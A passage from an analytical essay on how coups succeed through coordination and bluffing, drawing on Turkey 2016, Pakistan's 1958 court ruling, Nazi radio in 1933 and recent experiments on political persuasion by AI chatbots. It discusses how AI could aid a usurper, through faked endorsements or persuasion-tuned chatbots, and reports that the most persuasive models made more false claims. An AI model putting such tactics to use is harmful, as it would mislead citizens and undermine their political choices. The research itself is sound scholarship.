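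Orbach objects that Singh underrates ideology, and his two counterexamples show how legitimacy can limit a bluff. On the afternoon of 20 July 1944, German officers did not know whether Hitler had survived the conspirators' bomb, and many believed assurances that the whole army had joined the plot. Once Joseph Goebbels, the propaganda minister, announced on the radio that Hitler was alive, even supporters of the plot began to desert it. Both sides assumed that ordinary soldiers would not turn against Hitler while he lived, so the claim that the army had done so was no longer credible. In Tokyo in February 1936, some undecided officers seemed ready to join a revolt by lieutenants and captains, but nobody with influence could support it after the emperor ordered the army to put it down.

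In both cases, officers were still guessing what others would do, but long-held beliefs about who had the right to command shaped their guesses. Persuasion might therefore affect a coup by changing those beliefs in the years before it. This would be slow, and it would have to change what officers expected of each other as well as what each thought privately.

### An illustrative army of 100 commanders

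A worked example can separate the effect of a bluff from the effect of persuasion. Its numbers are invented for illustration.

In a hypothetical army of 100 commanders, ten are plotters and ten will never join them. The other 80 will join once they believe that enough others have, but their thresholds differ. Two will join at 21, two at 22, and so on up to 60.

Suppose everyone believes that *x* commanders have joined, where *x* is between 20 and 60. The number who then join, including the plotters, is

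10 + 2(*x* − 20) = 2*x* − 30.

Within this range, the result equals *x* only at the tipping point, where *x* is 30. If the commanders can reconsider after each round, once they see how many have actually joined, a starting belief below 30 falls and one above 30 rises.

| Starting belief | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 | After round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 20 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
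| 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 35 | 40 | 50 | 70 | 90 |

If the commanders initially believe that 25 have joined, the plotters end up alone. If they initially believe that 35 have, everyone joins except the ten who never would. Each commander's opinion of the government is the same in both cases.

Officers know that plotters exaggerate. If officers halve every claim, the plotters must claim more than 60 supporters to convince them that more than 30 commanders have joined. If officers believe only a quarter of each claim, no bluff can work, because even a claim that all 100 commanders have joined would lead them to believe that only 25 had.

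Now suppose that persuasive messages make all 80 waverers somewhat keener on the coup and lower every threshold by 5. The thresholds now run from 16 to 55, and the tipping point falls to 20, so officers who halve every claim need to hear a number above 40 instead of 60. The cascade still won't start without a bluff, because only the ten plotters have moved and the most willing waverers are waiting for 16. To remove the need for a bluff, persuasion would have to lower the thresholds by 11 instead of 5, so that two commanders would join on seeing the plotters alone. Those two would bring the total to 12, four more would then join, and so on up to 90.

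Small persuasion effects may therefore help only a usurper who already has a believable claim. The example also unrealistically assumes that all commanders count equally. In Capozza's model, weight in a coup comes from arms, command and proximity, and extra numbers alone add nothing. A tank battalion near the presidential palace may matter more than a dozen garrisons on the border.

### When people expect a bluff

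The commanders in the example discount claims by a fixed rule, but economists have studied what happens when people work out for themselves how much to believe.

In *Media Freedom in the Shadow of a Coup*, Boleslavsky, Shadmehr and Sonin model an officer who decides whether to depose a ruler, and citizens who then decide whether to protest to bring the ruler back. Citizens want to keep a good ruler and get rid of a bad one, but they may not know which kind they have. The officer knows more and has a stronger incentive to depose a bad ruler, so citizens treat a coup as evidence that the ruler was bad and are less inclined to protest. The officer can therefore bluff by sometimes deposing a good ruler too.

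How far he can take this depends on how often officers bluff. Let *b* be the probability, before the coup, that the ruler is bad, and let *q* be the probability that the officer would depose a good one. If he always deposes a bad one, the probability that a deposed ruler was bad is

*b* / (*b* + (1 − *b*)*q*).

With *b* at 30 per cent, again for illustration, a coup raises the probability that the ruler was bad to 81 per cent if officers would depose only one good ruler in ten. If they would depose every good ruler as well, the probability stays at 30 per cent, and citizens learn nothing from the coup. In the basic model, citizens do not protest at all if they think the ruler was at least as likely to be bad as good. With these numbers, that holds as long as officers would depose no more than three good rulers in seven, so bluffing works only while it is fairly rare.

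It also works better when citizens have no other source of information. The officer loses his advantage if a free press reports that the ruler is good, so Boleslavsky and colleagues conclude that a ruler who fears his own officers can gain from allowing some media freedom. They contrast two Soviet cases. In 1964, Nikita Khrushchev's rivals replaced the palace guards before the public learned that he had fallen. In 1991, when the press was partly free, protests began on the evening of the coup attempt.

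Chris Edmond's *Information Manipulation, Coordination, and Regime Change* (2013) models a regime that pays for propaganda to make itself look harder to overthrow than it is. The propaganda can help the regime survive even though citizens know what it is doing. A larger quantity of information can help the regime, while more reliable information can hurt it. Only the regime manipulates information in this model. Under that assumption, cheap AI content would plausibly help a usurper by raising the quantity of information and lowering its reliability. A new ruler would not have this advantage if opponents could also manipulate information, as Yeltsin's camp could in 1991.

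Capozza adds a reason for officers to hurry that doesn't depend on messages. The winners of a coup purge the losers, so undecided officers would rather commit early than wait. A reputation for brutality therefore helps plotters, but only up to a point, because nobody wants to join a junta that is too frightening.

It also matters whether officers receive a message in public. *Popular Protest and Elite Coordination in a Coup d'etat* models protest as a public signal that members of the elite use to coordinate against a leader. In the model, they react to the protest more strongly than the information it contains would justify, because each knows that the others have seen it too. Game theorists call something common knowledge when everybody knows it, knows that everybody else knows it, and so on. Singh told On the Media that broadcasting creates common knowledge, whereas Twitter mostly spreads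 information privately. Personalised AI messages have this weakness to a greater degree, because an officer who receives a letter written only for him learns nothing about what the officer in the next barracks has read.

### Turkey, 15 July 2016: a contest of broadcasts

Turkey's failed coup tested these ideas in a country with many television channels and smartphones. The plotters tried to overthrow President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, whose Justice and Development Party (AKP) had governed since 2002. The account below follows *Turkey* (Esen and Gumuscu, 2017), except for the time when state television carried the plotters' statement, which was around midnight.

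| Time | The plotters | The government and its supporters |
|---|---|---|
| About 10 p.m. | Jets fly over Ankara and tanks stop traffic on Istanbul's bridges. Soldiers raid army headquarters, the state broadcaster and telecommunications sites. | As the news spreads, AKP officials call emergency meetings and send text messages to members. |
| About 11 p.m. | | Prime Minister Binali Yıldırım calls the operation an insurrection, live on a news channel. |
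| Around midnight | A newsreader on state television reads a statement from an unnamed "Peace at Home Council". | AKP supporters are already gathering at party offices. |
| Just after midnight | | Erdoğan appears on CNN Türk by video call and asks people to go to the squares and the airport. Mosques begin calls to resist. |
| Early hours | Soldiers raid CNN Türk, too late. Others attack parliament, the intelligence agency and the hotel that Erdoğan has already left. | Crowds surround tanks. All the opposition parties in parliament denounce the coup. |
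| Early morning | Hundreds of soldiers surrender. | Most of the armed forces have clearly not joined. |

The Turkish plotters did try to make the coup look like an accomplished fact. They issued a televised statement and reportedly telephoned two opposition parties from the office of the chief of the general staff, Hulusi Akar, to say that the military chain of command had ordered the coup. But the plotters were mostly brigadier generals and colonels, and they were holding Akar captive at an air base. Both parties came out against them. The prime minister was already on television calling the operation an insurrection, which made the claim of a united army hard to believe.

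Singh thought the televised statement was weak because a newsreader read it and nobody signed it. He told On the Media that showing his face on television is risky for a general, so people expect him to do it only if he thinks he can win. A newsreader with soldiers in the studio hasn't chosen to take that risk. Singh contrasted the statement with the example of King Juan Carlos of Spain, who defeated a coup in 1981 by condemning it on television in military uniform.

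The plotters in Turkey captured a major station, much as the theory recommends, but they still could not control what people believed, because Erdoğan needed only a phone and one rival channel to reach the public. Based on this case, Orbach expects both sides in a modern coup to compete to shape what people believe, with neither able to silence the other.

### What moved people in Turkey

The government's messages spread very quickly. The head of the AKP office in Mamak, a district of Ankara, said party workers met within fifteen minutes of the first news and had contacted 105,000 members by text message and social media within half an hour. Thousands of people blocked the gate of the local army base, and its tanks never got out. These figures are the official's own, but Esen and Gumuscu also found that AKP supporters gathered elsewhere before Erdoğan spoke.

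The polling company KONDA surveyed people in Istanbul on 26 July. Of those who had taken to the streets before Erdoğan's call, 57 per cent were members of the AKP, and 83 per cent had voted for it the previous November. After his speech, the share of AKP voters rose to 90 per cent. The party had about ten million members in a country of some 80 million, so they were heavily overrepresented among the early protesters. Some respondents may have exaggerated how early they went out, since the government's side had won by the time of the survey and had begun mass arrests. Even so, the messages clearly brought out mainly people who already supported Erdoğan. Supporters learned from them where to go and that others were going, and there was little need to change anyone's opinion of him.

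The mosques reached a wider audience. Officials of the state's religious directorate told imams in more than 86,000 mosques to recite a prayer that normally announces a funeral, and most did so over loudspeakers. People who heard the call in the street knew that their neighbours had heard it too, which they couldn't know from a text message. Twitter users posted half a million messages with hashtags against the coup between midnight and 4 a.m., and reports from different parts of the cities helped people find out what was happening. The survey can't separate the effects of these channels, because many people will have encountered several of them within the hour.

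Physical obstacles also mattered. Local authorities in Istanbul used 6,000 trucks and earthmovers to block roads, helipads and communications facilities, and town halls elsewhere parked construction equipment across the gates of bases. By morning, the dead included 173 civilians and 62 police officers.

Analysts still disagree about whether crowds or officers decided the outcome. The Carnegie Endowment (2016) lists the plotters' poor tactics and their position outside the chain of command among the causes of failure, but gives most weight to society's response. In Singh's theory, crowds matter only if they influence officers. Esen and Gumuscu suggest that the crowds lowered the plotters' morale and may have led cautious officers to stay out. They add that nobody can know how a coup led by more senior figures would have gone. Luck also played a part, and DW notes that the outcome might have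 been quite different if the helicopter team sent for Erdoğan had arrived a few minutes earlier.

All of this assumes that the coup was genuine. An article in Small Wars Journal (2025) suggests that it was staged, partly because there was no economic crisis at the time, and accuses scholars of too readily accepting an increasingly authoritarian government's version of events. A reply in the same journal (2025) answers that the lack of a crisis proves little, because such conditions only raise or lower the risk of a coup, and adds that one forecast had ranked Turkey eleventh in the world for risk of a failed coup going into 2016. The reply is more convincing on this point, though much about who planned the coup is still unclear.

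Most of the Turkish armed forces had sided against the 2016 plotters, or at least failed to join them, in less than a night. If the usual account is right, persuasion did not limit how quickly officers chose sides. The plotters lacked a believable claim that the army was with them. The Nation's *Why Turkey's Coup Failed* points out that each earlier Turkish coup had come out of a political process that made it seem legitimate or built popular support for its aims. The 2016 plotters had done no such preparation, and better arguments sent out at midnight could hardly have replaced it.

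AI could help with that, for instance by fabricating an endorsement from a respected general. But commanders could check a fake endorsement by telephoning each other, and the president could undermine it by appearing on other channels. If such fakes became common, officers might also trust genuine announcements less. In the example of the 100 commanders, a bluff can work if they believe half of what they hear, but not if they believe a quarter. Fakes could then slow down even a coup with plenty of real support, because its leaders would have to prove that support in person.

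### Pakistan 1958: a court that asked only whether the coup had worked

Pakistan's Supreme Court accepted the 1958 coup mainly because it had succeeded, even though judges seem more open to argument than officers, since weighing arguments is their job.

On 7 October 1958, Pakistan's president, Iskander Mirza, abrogated the constitution, dismissed the government, dissolved the assemblies and declared martial law. He put General Ayub Khan, the army's commander, in charge of enforcing it. It was a self-coup backed by the army. Three days later, Mirza issued an order that kept the courts running and most existing laws in force but left out the constitution's fundamental rights.

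At the time of the coup, the Supreme Court was about to hear an unrelated appeal. A council of elders had convicted a man called Dosso of murder under the Frontier Crimes Regulation, a colonial-era law. The High Court had ruled in his favour because the procedure violated the constitution's guarantee of equality before the law. Mirza abolished the constitution before the Supreme Court heard the case, so the judges had to decide whether he had the legal power to do so in order to decide whether Dosso still had that right.

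In *State v. Dosso*, decided on 27 October, Chief Justice Muhammad Munir based his answer on the work of the Austrian legal theorist Hans Kelsen. Kelsen argued that a constitution is valid only as part of a legal order that people largely follow. If revolutionaries replace the constitution and people begin to follow the new rules, a new legal order exists, but if the revolutionaries fail, their acts are treason under the old one. Munir concluded that a successful coup is itself a lawful way of changing a constitution, and that the test of success is whether the new rulers can make people obey. Mirza's orders passed this test of effective control, so they were law and Dosso had lost his constitutional right.

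On this reasoning, acquiescence is enough to create legality, so the judges did not have to look for approval or legitimacy. They also had little time to observe how far people were obeying, since only twenty days had passed. Their own ruling also affected what they were measuring, because a new order is more effective once the highest court enforces it. A judgment that a coup has succeeded can therefore help it succeed, much as a broadcast to officers can.

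The ruling did not protect Mirza. On the night of 27 October, hours after the court had upheld Mirza's new order, Ayub forced him to resign, and Mirza went into exile. The army's obedience to Ayub decided who would govern, and the court's reasoning applied equally well to his rule.

Later judges rejected this reasoning but sometimes reached the same results. In *Asma Jilani v. Government of the Punjab* (1972), the Supreme Court overruled *Dosso*. It held that Munir had misused Kelsen, whose theory describes when a legal order exists and does not oblige judges to endorse whoever seizes power. It also called General Yahya Khan, who had taken over from Ayub in 1969, a usurper. But Yahya had lost power after Pakistan's defeat in the 1971 war, so the judges were not defying a sitting ruler.

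General Muhammad Zia-ul-Haq seized power in July 1977, and the court upheld his takeover that November in *Begum Nusrat Bhutto v. Chief of Army Staff*. This time the judges relied on necessity, the idea that an otherwise unlawful act can be justified to save the state, and expected Zia to hold elections. He stayed in power until his death in 1988. In May 2000, in *Zafar Ali Shah v. Pervez Musharraf*, the court again used necessity to validate the coup General Pervez Musharraf had carried out seven months earlier, and gave him three years to hold elections. Parliament amended the constitution in 2010 to forbid courts from validating such seizures.

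The necessity judgments left more room for persuasion than *Dosso* had, because a ruler could argue about how serious the crisis was and how soon he would leave. But the generals changed who sat on the court rather than rely on argument. Zia replaced the chief justice before the court ruled in 1977. In January 2000, Musharraf required judges to swear a new oath, and six Supreme Court judges, including the chief justice, refused and lost their posts. The remaining judges then heard the challenge to his coup.

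AI could draft a government's legal brief in minutes, but none of these rulings had been delayed by a lack of legal argument. Munir found his theory in a book that had been in print for years. The court reached the question within three weeks because a suitable appeal was already pending. In the later cases, it had to wait for opponents to file a challenge and for lawyers to argue it. Soldiers and officials obeyed the new rulers from the first days, without waiting for the court.

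## Germany 1933: what five weeks of radio control changed

Adolf Hitler needed votes soon after taking office, unlike Pakistan's generals, who asked nothing of the public in their first weeks. President Paul von Hindenburg appointed him chancellor of Germany on 30 January 1933, five weeks before an election. Hitler's Nazi party had won a third of the vote at the previous one. He also gained control of the national radio, on which he had never spoken.

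Germany in 1933 is the best-measured case of a new government using a mass medium for its own ends. *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov et al., 2015) compared places with good and bad reception to estimate how many votes the broadcasts won. Hitler took office legally and then dismantled the constitution, so the case resembles a self-coup more than a coup.

### Radio before and after 30 January

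German broadcasting began in 1923. From 1926, a regulation banned political content, and listeners heard mainly concerts, plays, sport and lectures. The content first changed in 1929. The Nazis and other right-wing parties organised a referendum against the reparations that Germany owed for the First World War, and the government campaigned against the proposal on the radio. From then on, political programmes favoured the government of the day and hardly ever included a Nazi.

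The second change came with Hitler's appointment. Between 1 February and the election on 5 March, Nazi officials made 28 radio appearances, including 16 by Hitler. They had made four in the previous ten years.

| Election | Political slant of the radio | Nazi appearances during the campaign | Nazi vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 1928 | None | 0 | 2.6% |
| September 1930 | For the government | 0 | 18.3% |
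| July 1932 | For the government | 3 | 37.3% |
| November 1932 | For the government | 0 | 33.1% |
| March 1933 | For the Nazis | 28 | 43.9% |

The Nazis inherited this network already centralised, with an audience that tuned in mostly for programmes unrelated to politics. In the second half of 1932, the state had put the regional broadcasters under the Ministry of the Interior, and the interior minister had ordered them all to carry a daily "Government Hour".

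Much else changed in the same five weeks. After the parliament building burned, the Reichstag Fire Decree of 28 February suspended most civil liberties and restricted the press. The authorities arrested Communist leaders, and Nazis violently attacked Social Democratic meetings. The vote on 5 March was therefore only partly free. The Nazi share of the vote rose by 10.8 points from November, but it is hard to tell how much of that rise came from radio.

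### How to separate radio from everything else

Comparing radio owners with non-owners would be misleading. The monthly fee alone equalled about four hours' pay for an unskilled worker, and owners tended to be richer and more urban. They might have voted differently from non-owners even without hearing any propaganda.

Adena and colleagues therefore used signal strength. They calculated how strong the signal would have been in each of more than 900 districts from the location, frequency and power of each transmitter and the terrain around it. They then used radio subscription records to convert signal strength into a predicted share of households with a subscription.

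Broadcasters had placed transmitters where they would reach the most people, so signal strength was not random either. The study adjusted for population, distance to the nearest big city, religion, occupation, unemployment and each district's votes in 1924, before radio was widely available.

The two changes in radio content provide a further check on whether radio affected the vote. In 1928, when radio was apolitical, the Nazi vote was unrelated to signal strength. In 1930, when radio favoured the government, the Nazi vote grew more slowly where reception was good. In 1933, under Nazi control, it grew faster there. To explain this pattern, any other difference between the districts would have to hold the Nazis back in 1930 and help them in 1933. New transmitters cannot explain it, because the reversal also appears in estimates that use the signal from a single year throughout.

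Repression is harder to rule out, because it also began in early 1933. A nationwide decree would not bias a comparison between districts, but repression may have been heavier where the signal was strong, because towns had better reception and probably also more socialists to arrest. The adjustments for population and urban status should remove part of this bias. The paper's checks suggest that any remaining bias makes the 1933 effect look too small.

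### A gain of 2.9 points

For every extra percentage point of households with a predicted subscription, the Nazi share rose by a further 0.128 points between November 1932 and March 1933. Suppose that 15 per cent of households subscribed in one district and 25 per cent in another. The Nazi vote would then have grown by about 1.3 points more in the second. In the average district, the predicted share was 22.83 per cent, so the effect of radio was

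0.128 × 22.83 ≈ 2.9 percentage points.

Adena and colleagues conclude that switching off the radio in January 1933 would have cut the Nazi vote share from 43.9 to 41.0 per cent. The difference is about a quarter of what the party gained after the November election.

This calculation goes slightly beyond the data, because no district was without radio. In 1931, the district with the fewest subscriptions had more than four per hundred households. The method also misses any effect that was equally strong everywhere. For example, if people without a radio read Hitler's speeches in the next day's newspaper, the broadcasts may have won votes that don't appear in a comparison of districts.

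Radio had been slanted against the Nazis until January. The estimate compares a November vote that followed hostile broadcasts with a March vote that followed friendly ones, so some of the 2.9 points may have come from the hostile broadcasts stopping. In the study's main model, the two slants are equally strong. If that is right, and if the influence of the old broadcasts would have worn off by March, the Nazis would have made about half of the gain even if radio had gone silent, without any persuasion by Nazi speeches.

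The 2.9-point shift may have given the Nazis and their nationalist coalition partner their majority. Together they won about 52 per cent of the vote in March, and without those points they would have had about 49, unless the partner had picked up some of the lost votes. But Hitler was already chancellor and had the police behind him. Later that month, he needed a two-thirds majority to pass the Enabling Act, which let his government issue decrees without consulting parliament. He would have depended on the Catholic Centre Party's votes for that with or without the shift.

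Radio had helped the republic more than it later helped Hitler. Adena and colleagues estimate that without it the Nazis would have won 22.3 per cent of the vote in September 1930 instead of 18.2. Assuming four voters per subscription, they also calculate that broadcasts changed the behaviour of 36.8 per cent of the audience in 1930 and 9.8 per cent in 1933, a measure called the persuasion rate.

They suggest several reasons for the gap. The Nazi campaign of 1933 was aimed at poor workers, who seldom owned a radio, and it was shorter than the campaign of 1930. It is also easier to talk people out of voting for a party than into it, since those who are put off can stay at home. A usurper who needs only acquiescence has an easier task than one who needs active support.

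The effect on party membership looks much larger. In 1932, joining the Nazi party was unrelated to signal strength. Between February and May 1933, more people joined where reception was good, and Adena and colleagues estimate that radio accounted for 58 per cent of the new members in the first two months of Nazi broadcasting. So many people applied that the party stopped accepting members in May.

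Membership is harder to interpret than a vote, because the ballot was still officially secret, whereas joining the party could help somebody keep a job in the new state. A teacher who joined after hearing Hitler on the radio may have admired him, or may have concluded that the Nazis were there to stay and that her colleagues would soon join too. Membership records can't show whether radio created approval or changed her second-order beliefs and so produced acquiescence.

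### Where the broadcasts backfired

Later elections under the dictatorship are poor evidence of what voters wanted, so for the second half of the 1930s Adena and colleagues measured support for the regime's anti-Semitism. They counted anti-Semitic letters to the Nazi newspaper *Der Stürmer* and Jews deported before 1942, mostly after ordinary Germans denounced them. They also recorded where attackers damaged or destroyed synagogues in November 1938.

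On average, towns with a stronger signal had more deportations and sent more letters. An increase in signal strength of one standard deviation, a standard measure of how much the signal varied between towns, raised deportations by 21 per cent. Radio had its largest effect in places with a history of anti-Semitism, as measured by pogroms during the Black Death of 1348 to 1350 and by the 1924 vote for an extreme nationalist party. But in towns that had had a sizeable Jewish community and no history of anti-Semitism, better reception went with fewer deportations and fewer letters.

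The paper uses this backlash to distinguish two ways propaganda might work. It might persuade, so that a listener comes to hate Jews more. It might also coordinate, by telling a listener who already hates them that he can now denounce a neighbour without being punished. Coup broadcasts work mostly by coordinating people.

A message that denunciation is safe might increase denunciations, or leave the number unchanged where nobody wants to denounce anyone, but it seems unlikely to reduce them. Adena and colleagues conclude that at least part of the broadcasts' effect came from changes in people's own opinions. Some listeners apparently found the broadcasts repellent and thought worse of the regime, which may have led some of them to hide Jews.

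This is a good argument that opinions moved, but it does not show how much of the increase in the anti-Semitic towns was persuasion, and most of it could still have been coordination. Broadcasts could also have reduced deportations without changing anybody's views, by warning Jews and their friends that danger was growing. The fall in letters to *Der Stürmer* is harder to explain this way, since a warning to the victims would not stop an anti-Semite from writing to a newspaper. A pogrom six centuries earlier is also only a rough guide to what people thought in 1935.

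### Did Nazi propaganda matter as much as the Nazis claimed?

Joseph Goebbels, the propaganda minister, wrote of the 1933 campaign, "We shall stage a masterpiece of propaganda." That August he claimed that the Nazis could not have taken power without radio. That claim is implausible, because they had almost no access to radio until they were in office, and their vote had risen from 2.6 to 37.3 per cent while nearly all political broadcasting opposed them.

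Historians have long distrusted such boasts. Bessel (1980) titled his study *The rise of the NSDAP and the myth of Nazi propaganda*. Adena and colleagues quote Zimmermann (2006), who argued that Goebbels's insistence on his own power had misled later generations of historians, and that propaganda added little to the other causes of the Nazis' rise.

Newspapers provide some of the best evidence for the sceptics. Hung, in *To Constantly Swim against the Tide Is Suicide*, describes how Germany's big liberal publishers attacked Hitler for years in papers with millions of readers. The Nazis' own press was disorganised and had a fraction of the circulation, yet their vote grew sevenfold between 1928 and 1930. Hermann Ullstein, a former co-owner of the largest publishing house, later estimated that half of his readers had privately come to support Hitler while still taking the paper. In October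 1929, a manager at one of the firm's Berlin branches reported that many long-standing subscribers had cancelled the *Vossische Zeitung*, its flagship paper, because it had become too partisan.

Hung concludes that readers chose what to accept from their newspapers and ignored the rest, including advice on how to vote. His examples show that a large readership does not guarantee influence. They don't show that the liberal press had no effect, because nobody knows how many more of its readers would have voted for Hitler without it. In 1930, for example, the Nazi vote soared despite hostile radio broadcasts, but Adena and colleagues estimate that it would have risen even more without them.

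Selb and Munzert (2018), in *Examining a Most Likely Case for Strong Campaign Effects*, used data on Hitler's public appearances between 1927 and 1933 to estimate how his speeches affected the vote. The effect was negligible, according to the abstract quoted in The Forward's *How Much Did Hitler’s Speeches Really Help The Nazis?*, except in the 1932 presidential runoff, which followed an "extraordinarily short, intense, and one-sided campaign".

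That description also fits the radio campaign of 1933, so the two results are compatible. Hitler was a notorious orator, but his speeches changed few votes when opponents could answer. Silencing those opponents may have mattered more than anything he said. Even Eugen Hadamovsky, in a Nazi treatise on propaganda translated in the German Propaganda Archive, insisted that propaganda is "more than using words" and must be joined to power.

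The disagreement is also smaller than it seems, because someone can accept the figure of 2.9 points and still believe that economic misery, violence and the weakness of the other parties explain most of the Nazi vote.

### From radio to AI

Five weeks of radio control measurably shifted voting, which is the closest measure of approval in a partly free election. This refutes the strongest version of the sceptics' argument, that no medium can speed up acceptance within weeks. But the shift was small for a government that had shut every party except its coalition partner out of radio.

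By the summer of 1933, without waiting for broadcasts to win everyone over, the Nazis had outlawed all other parties, closed the independent newspapers, abolished the trade unions and put their own officials in charge of local government. They took another year and a half to consolidate power fully, particularly over the judiciary. Sceptics can fairly point out that radio did not spare Hitler this work. But judges can accept a new ruler long before he controls the courts, as in Pakistan, where the Supreme Court upheld the 1958 coup within three weeks.

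How far the result applies to AI depends first on who controls the channel. When the government took over German radio in 1933, its opponents could no longer use it. AI-written messages don't give a new ruler that advantage, because his opponents can produce them too. A closer parallel would be a ruler who took control of an AI assistant that millions of people already used for other purposes, much as Germans had bought radios for music and sport. Even then, his opponents might still reach people through other channels, as Erdoğan did during the 2016 coup attempt in Turkey.

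AI could reach far more people than radio did. Only a third of German households owned a radio in 1934, and the workers whom the Nazis most wanted to win over were among the least likely to have one. Scaling the estimated effect to a full audience would give a shift of about 13 points. That figure is far too speculative to rely on, because it assumes that households without a radio would have responded like those with one, but it does suggest that limited reach is one reason the measured effect was small. The 2.9 points apply to the whole electorate, unlike the results of experiments with AI conversations, which apply to willing participants.

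AI can also tailor messages, which radio could not. Every listener in range heard the same anti-Semitic broadcasts, including people who were disgusted by them. An AI system with information about its audience could send those people something milder. But private messages would be less effective than radio at coordinating people. People might also compare messages and discover that the ruler was promising different things to different people.

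The study offers little guidance on how long the persuasion lasted. Germany held no competitive election after March 1933, so nobody can tell whether the voters won over by radio would still have supported Hitler months later. The study also doesn't cover a ruler who starts with little support. Hitler already had the support of a third of the electorate, and the backlash in the less anti-Semitic towns suggests that similar broadcasts could have harmed a ruler whose message most people disliked.

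## The AI conversation experiments: how far opinions move and for how long

Unlike a radio speech, a chatbot can answer each person's objections as they raise them, and it can hold millions of conversations at once. An early paper, *Artificial Influence* (2023), argued that this could change mass opinion quickly, because the change would not have to spread from the first converts to their friends.

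This assumes that conversations with a machine change minds and that millions of people will have them. Researchers have since tested the first assumption on more than 100,000 people, and the results support it fairly well. The second assumption is much more doubtful.

### The *Levers* study: about nine points in nine minutes

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments, run by a team from the UK government's AI Security Institute and several universities. Between December 2024 and May 2025, the team recruited 76,977 adults in the UK through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each person rated their agreement with three statements about one political issue from 0 to 100. Those in the treatment group then chatted with one of 19 language models, instructed to argue for a particular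 position, and rated the same statements again. The 707 positions covered subjects from healthcare to national security and were balanced between left and right. People could leave after two turns without losing their fee, but the average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes.

Persuasive conversations moved opinions by an average of 9.4 points across the versions tested, compared with a control group that had no such conversation. On average, someone who would have answered 40 without one answered about 49. Among people who had disagreed with the chatbot's position beforehand, the effect was 15.2 points.

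Some participants read a 200-word message by OpenAI's GPT-4o or GPT-4.5 instead of talking to the model. Conversation moved opinion further than the message did, by 2.9 points for GPT-4o and 3.6 points for GPT-4.5. Hackenburg and colleagues report these differences as advantages of 41 and 52 per cent. The 41 per cent is uncertain, because they also put the effect of GPT-4o's message at 6.1 points, which implies 48 per cent.

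A smaller study, *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025), had found that neither interactive messages nor messages customised to the recipient were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. The *Levers* study is the better guide on interaction, because a small experiment can easily miss a difference of three points.

### Training and instructions mattered more than size

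Larger models were only moderately more persuasive. A model trained with ten times the computing power moved opinion about 1.6 points more. Post-training, the further training developers give a model after it has learned to predict text, made a bigger difference. OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinion 3.5 points more than the August 2024 version, although the two were presumably about the same size.

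The researchers also tried post-training models to be more persuasive. They trained a second model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would shift someone's opinion. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least twelve replies and the second model picked the one it predicted would be most persuasive. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the older GPT-4o. The same method added only 0.6 points to the commercial models on average. Training a model to imitate the most successful conversations brought no clear gain.

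A usurper would therefore not need a leading AI company's help to build a persuasive chatbot. His opponents would not need it either, so he could not count on having better arguments than theirs.

The models also received one of eight instructions on how to persuade. The most effective, to supply facts and evidence, moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a bare instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Appeals to the listener's moral values did worse than the bare instruction, as did deep canvassing, in which the persuader first draws out the other person's views at length.

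Hackenburg and colleagues attribute much of the difference to information density, meaning the number of checkable claims in a conversation. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and the number of claims explained 44 per cent of the variation across all conditions. The researchers assigned the instructions at random but not the number of claims, so something else about the fact-heavy conversations may have helped, such as the AI sounding like an expert.

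The estimated effect was 15.9 points, or 26.1 among people who initially disagreed, when the model, training, instructions and personal data were all at their most persuasive settings.

If facts are what persuade people, a new ruler would have few to use in his favor in the first week, because he has not yet achieved anything. He would have more to say about the faults of the government he has just removed. Fujimori relied on such criticism in his campaign against Congress in Peru, though he campaigned for months before dissolving it.

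### What a file on each person adds

Using personal data to tailor messages, a common focus of fears about AI persuasion, added an average of 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5 in *Levers*. The paper tested three methods: giving the model each person's initial rating and written reasons, training models on conversations that included such information along with details like age, education and party, and using these data to choose between candidate replies. No method added more than 1 point.

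But the ordinary chatbot in this comparison also adapted to its user, because it answered each objection. The 0.43 points therefore measure only what personal data adds to a conversation that is already responsive. A secret police force with records on every citizen would gain little from feeding them to a chatbot. If a ruler sent out personalised letters instead, they could draw on the same data but couldn't answer objections.

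Targeting helps only if the same message affects different people differently, and *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* notes that researchers disagree about how much these effects vary. Experiments on British policy questions may understate how much they would vary after a coup. A seizure of power might divide the public as sharply as Nazi radio divided its listeners, and targeting could then add more than half a point to a message's effect.

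### The most persuasive chatbots made more false claims

The researchers extracted 466,769 checkable claims from the conversations. An AI model with web search rated each one for accuracy, and its ratings agreed closely with those of two professional fact-checkers on a sample. Overall, it rated 81 per cent of the claims as accurate.

Accuracy tended to fall as persuasion rose. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to rely on facts, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. In the most persuasive conditions, conversations contained an average of 22.5 claims, 30 per cent of them inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16 per cent across all conditions.

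The falsehoods do not seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to fabricate information, its claims became slightly less accurate but it persuaded people no better. False claims may appear because a model pushed to produce more and more facts runs out of true ones.

Such errors could do a ruler more harm outside an experiment. Participants had a few minutes and little reason to check anything, but if a chatbot assures a civil servant that salaries are safe, the civil servant will learn at the next payday whether that was true.

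### Election candidates moved less than policies

Opinions about famous politicians were harder to shift. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments around elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), a commentary in Nature, reports that more than 2,300 Americans each exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential election. The conversations raised support for the candidate the model argued for by about 2 to 3 points on a scale from 0 to 100.

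The AI conversations worked best on people who opposed the candidate the model supported. The Doctor Will See You Now, a health news site, reports that the pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, about four times the effect of traditional adverts in the previous two elections. The pro-Trump model moved Harris voters 1.51 points towards Trump. The Canadian and Polish experiments had 1,530 and 2,118 participants.

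The same researchers tested a Massachusetts ballot proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs and found an effect of more than ten points. Most voters had presumably thought much less about psychedelics than about Trump. Earlier research that Hackenburg and colleagues cite found that information about a candidate persuades people more when they know less about him. If the same holds after a coup, AI persuasion would help an obscure colonel more than it would help a president who has governed for years and then dissolves parliament.

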